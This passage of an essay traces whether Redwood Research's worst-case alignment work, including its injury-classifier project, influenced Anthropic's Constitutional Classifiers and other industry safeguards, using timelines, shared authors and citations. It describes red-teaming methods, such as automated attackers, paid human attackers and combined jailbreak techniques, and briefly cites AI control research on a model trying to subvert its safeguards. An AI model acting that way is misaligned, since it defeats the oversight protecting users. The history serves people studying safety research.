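
- Ideas, such as the goal of never failing even once. The best evidence is a later researcher who gives credit for the idea. A distinctive detail that turns up in both places is weaker evidence.
- People who took part in the earlier work, or read it closely, and later made decisions about the safeguards. This shows that they had a chance to apply what they knew, but not that they did.
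- Techniques. Researchers usually name a source where they describe a method, so a missing credit counts for something here, particularly if the method was available elsewhere.
- Measures, such as how long an attacker needs. The evidence is the same as for techniques, although two teams can easily invent an obvious measure separately.

### The order of events

Work on worst-case alignment and on badly behaved chatbots goes back to at least 2016. That year Christiano published *Learning with catastrophes*, and Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Perez and colleagues open their paper on automated red-teaming with Microsoft's admission that it had made "a critical oversight", and offer their method as a way to catch such oversights before release.

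| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Dinan and colleagues describe a filter for offensive messages trained on human attacks |
| August 2021 | Redwood starts its injury project, which it announces later that year |
| February 2022 | Perez and colleagues publish DeepMind's automated red-teaming |
| April 2022 | Anthropic describes models trained on its own red-teaming data |
| May 2022 | Redwood releases the paper by Ziegler and colleagues |
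| August 2022 | Anthropic releases the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and OpenAI describes its moderation classifier |
| December 2023 | Meta describes Llama Guard |
| December 2024 | Wang and colleagues publish their study of bomb-making requests |
| January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues publish *Constitutional Classifiers* |

DeepMind's paper came out three months before Redwood's, so it can't have drawn on Redwood's results. Ziegler and colleagues cite it in Redwood's paper, and suggest that future work look for better ways to train automated attackers by reinforcement learning. Anthropic was also paying people to attack its models, and training on the results, before Redwood's paper appeared. Researchers at either company could have known about Redwood's plans from the 2021 announcement, but that isn't evidence that they used them.

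### People who worked on both

Ziegler and colleagues say that Christiano originally proposed their project, and they thank 16 people for reading drafts. Four of those readers, Jared Kaplan, Jan Leike, Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez, later co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers*. Kaplan and Perez were among the five people who chose the direction of the classifier project. Perez supervised its first stages with Bowman's support, and Mrinank Sharma supervised the later ones with support from Leike and Kaplan.

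Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt are among the ten people Sharma and colleagues thank for feedback and discussions during Anthropic's research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read Redwood's drafts in 2022 and later gave feedback on both of Anthropic's main classifier papers.

At least two people worked on both alignment research and safeguards. Shauna Kravec contributed to Redwood's injury project and co-wrote Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study. Fabien Roger wrote a 2023 paper with Greenblatt and Shlegeris on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to subvert its safeguards. He then co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic study of low-compute classifiers that, like linear probes, reuse the guarded model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues discuss that study as related work.

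So the people who directed Anthropic's classifiers almost certainly knew what Redwood had tried and how it had turned out. It is much harder to say whether this changed their work. AI safety was a small field in 2022, and the same names appear in the acknowledgements of many of its papers. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and would probably have had a say in its safeguards whatever he had read. Perez had already led DeepMind's work on automated attacks when he read Redwood's draft, so he came to the later project knowing at least two earlier lines of work.

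### Who cites Redwood's paper

Ganguli and colleagues do cite Redwood's paper. It is one of a dozen they list when they describe their work as "heavily inspired by and related to" earlier research that attacked language classifiers. But they name the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots, and Google's LaMDA chatbot as the projects most similar to their own. Redwood's paper seems to have been only a small part of their inspiration.

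The bomb-making study contains the clearest acknowledgement. Wang and colleagues call their project "quite similar" to Redwood's and say it shares the aim of high-stakes reliability. The main differences they list are that they used more powerful classifiers and tried other defences instead of training on attacks written by people. They add that neither project succeeded.

According to the bomb-making study, Perez led its initial direction, about two years after he read Redwood's draft. Its co-authors also included Sharma and Jesse Mu, who went on to help lead *Constitutional Classifiers*. Ideas therefore had a short, well-documented route from Redwood to Anthropic. But the two Anthropic projects must have overlapped, because their papers appeared less than two months apart. Anthropic can't have waited for the finished bomb-making study before starting work on the classifiers.

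Wang and colleagues also count a failure only if it is "competent". They exclude attacks that get a model to repeat what the attacker has just told it, or to recite a string the attacker chose in advance, because a far weaker model could fail in the same way. This is a more specific similarity to earlier work, since Ziegler's retrospective had recommended test tasks that take competence to fail. Wang and colleagues give no source for their rule, so they may have borrowed it or worked it out for themselves.

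The evidence of influence is weaker for the product itself. Sharma and colleagues do not cite Redwood's 2022 paper. They credit OpenAI's moderation team for work on data quality and synthetic examples, mention Llama Guard as another effective classifier, and cite Perez and colleagues for automated red-teaming. They cite the bomb-making study only as related work on a narrower problem. Cunningham and colleagues do not cite Redwood's 2022 paper either. They do cite a 2025 paper by researchers connected with Redwood on combining several monitors within a budget, but mainly to contrast its search for the best strategy with their own simpler approach.

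The omission by itself probably doesn't mean that Redwood had no influence. More surprisingly, the 2025 reference list also leaves out *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own 2022 paper on using written principles to train a harmless assistant, and hardly anyone would conclude that this paper had no influence on Constitutional Classifiers. The list was evidently not intended to cover every influence on the method.

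Anthropic says it did the work to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that it turned to classifiers because fine-tuning on successful attacks had not generalised well. It does not mention Redwood in either reason. Redwood's results could have suggested the lesson about fine-tuning, but Anthropic says it learned this from its own experiments.

There is even less evidence that Anthropic adopted Redwood's techniques or measures. Anthropic describes nothing like the rewriting tool that Redwood gave its contractors. It built its test attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques, a method it credits to a 2024 paper from another group. It withheld some details for security, so it could have borrowed from Redwood without disclosing it.

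The measures Anthropic used are weak evidence of influence. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed judging a system by how hard it is to find a new failure, and Anthropic reported thousands of hours of attempted attacks. But Sharma and colleagues cite only a statistics paper for their estimate, and hours are an obvious thing to count when people are working for rewards. Anthropic later switched to vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a measure Redwood never used.

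### Origins outside worst-case alignment

Most parts of these safeguards have a documented source outside alignment research. Content moderation supplied classifiers for harmful text and ways to find rare examples to train them on. Research on chatbot safety supplied the practice of paying people to provoke a model and then training on what they found. It also produced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which DeepMind used to train its classifier for offensive replies.

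Anthropic also drew on platform moderation, not Redwood's paper, in deciding how to treat the people who carried out and reviewed the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals in trust and safety, the people who handle abuse at technology companies. On their advice, the team gave specific warnings about upsetting material and let reviewers skip a conversation after seeing a preview. It also paid reviewers for their time instead of setting quotas.

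The bounty programme and the expectation that attackers will eventually get around any defence both come from computer security. Cunningham and colleagues cite a security-engineering textbook for the latter. Sharma and colleagues use a "swiss-cheese" model of defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. The model comes from James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, which they cite.

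Redwood borrowed from outside alignment too. Ziegler and colleagues took adversarial training from research on image classifiers and called Dinan and colleagues' filter the closest precedent for their use of human attackers. They also highlighted influential words, following a 2019 tool by Eric Wallace and colleagues for writing quiz questions that defeat a computer. Wallace later co-wrote OpenAI research on making reasoning models more robust. A company that learned from any of this work could have developed methods like Redwood's without reading Redwood's research.

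Some of the earlier work belongs to both traditions. A 2018 paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, challenged researchers to build an image classifier that agrees with people on every clear picture, not just on slightly altered ones. Christiano wrote it with several others, including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce adversarial training. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, two other co-authors, later worked at Anthropic, where Olsson helped generate the classifiers' synthetic training data. Redwood cites the paper for its decision to let attackers write anything, and Wang and colleagues call the paper's problem "very similar" to theirs. The paper probably explains some of the similarity between Redwood's project and Anthropic's.

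Alignment research outside the worst-case tradition had a much clearer influence. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and others published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Ganguli and colleagues cite it for the preference model behind their two most effective defences. In 2019, Ziegler, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others applied the approach to language models. Perez and colleagues, whose work Irving supervised, cite that paper among the sources of the penalty that keeps their automated attacker from converging on a single question. In both cases, the later researchers cite the earlier work at the point where they use the technique. But these methods were designed to improve average behaviour rather than to rule out the worst case.

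### Whether companies would have built the same safeguards anyway

There is a strong case that companies would have built the filters and red-teaming tools without alignment research. Offensive chatbots had embarrassed them, and their businesses already needed moderation, so they had reasons to build filters and attack their own products even if they weren't thinking about catastrophe. Facebook's researchers had trained a classifier on human attacks two years before Redwood began. OpenAI's moderation team encountered the problem of rare harmful text in its own traffic and solved much of it there. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already used an arrangement similar to their cascade of classifiers.

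OpenAI is an imperfect comparison, however, because it employed many alignment researchers, including Leike, who worked there when he read Redwood's draft. Meta is a better comparison, and it built both attack-trained filters and Llama Guard. But Llama Guard's training data began with prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming study, so its makers were not working in isolation either.

The case for alignment's influence is strongest for the extreme standard of reliability, which Meta's classifiers lack. A moderation team can tolerate missing a small share of insults because one more insult does limited damage. Anthropic focused on a few kinds of weapon that hardly any users ask about and invited hundreds of people to attack its safeguards. It tested a prototype that refused far too much ordinary traffic to be released, to find out whether strong protection was possible at all. Commercial pressure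 would probably not have led a company to start there. The work came out of a policy for preventing catastrophes, and several of the people in charge had read and discussed research on preventing them.

Fear of chemical and biological weapons is much older than AI alignment, though, and governments or biosecurity specialists might have pushed companies in the same direction. Anthropic also didn't adopt Redwood's standard, since it accepted that individual harmful answers would get through. Sharma and colleagues mention that a constitution could be rewritten to cover misaligned models, citing Greenblatt and Shlegeris's paper on AI control, but they built their classifiers to stop misuse by people.

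Companies would likely have had automated attackers and safeguard classifiers by now even without research on worst-case alignment. They would probably have aimed these tools at more ordinary harms, and might have taken longer to test them this hard against rare and extreme ones.

Redwood's injury project seems to have mattered less to these safeguards than the wider concern with catastrophe. Critics had called its result predictable, and if they were right, experienced researchers had little to learn from it. In its own retrospective, Redwood claimed only weak evidence about what a better-run project might achieve. The bomb-making study explicitly compares itself with the injury project and might have looked different without it, but nothing in the published record suggests that the classifiers Anthropic later deployed would have been different.
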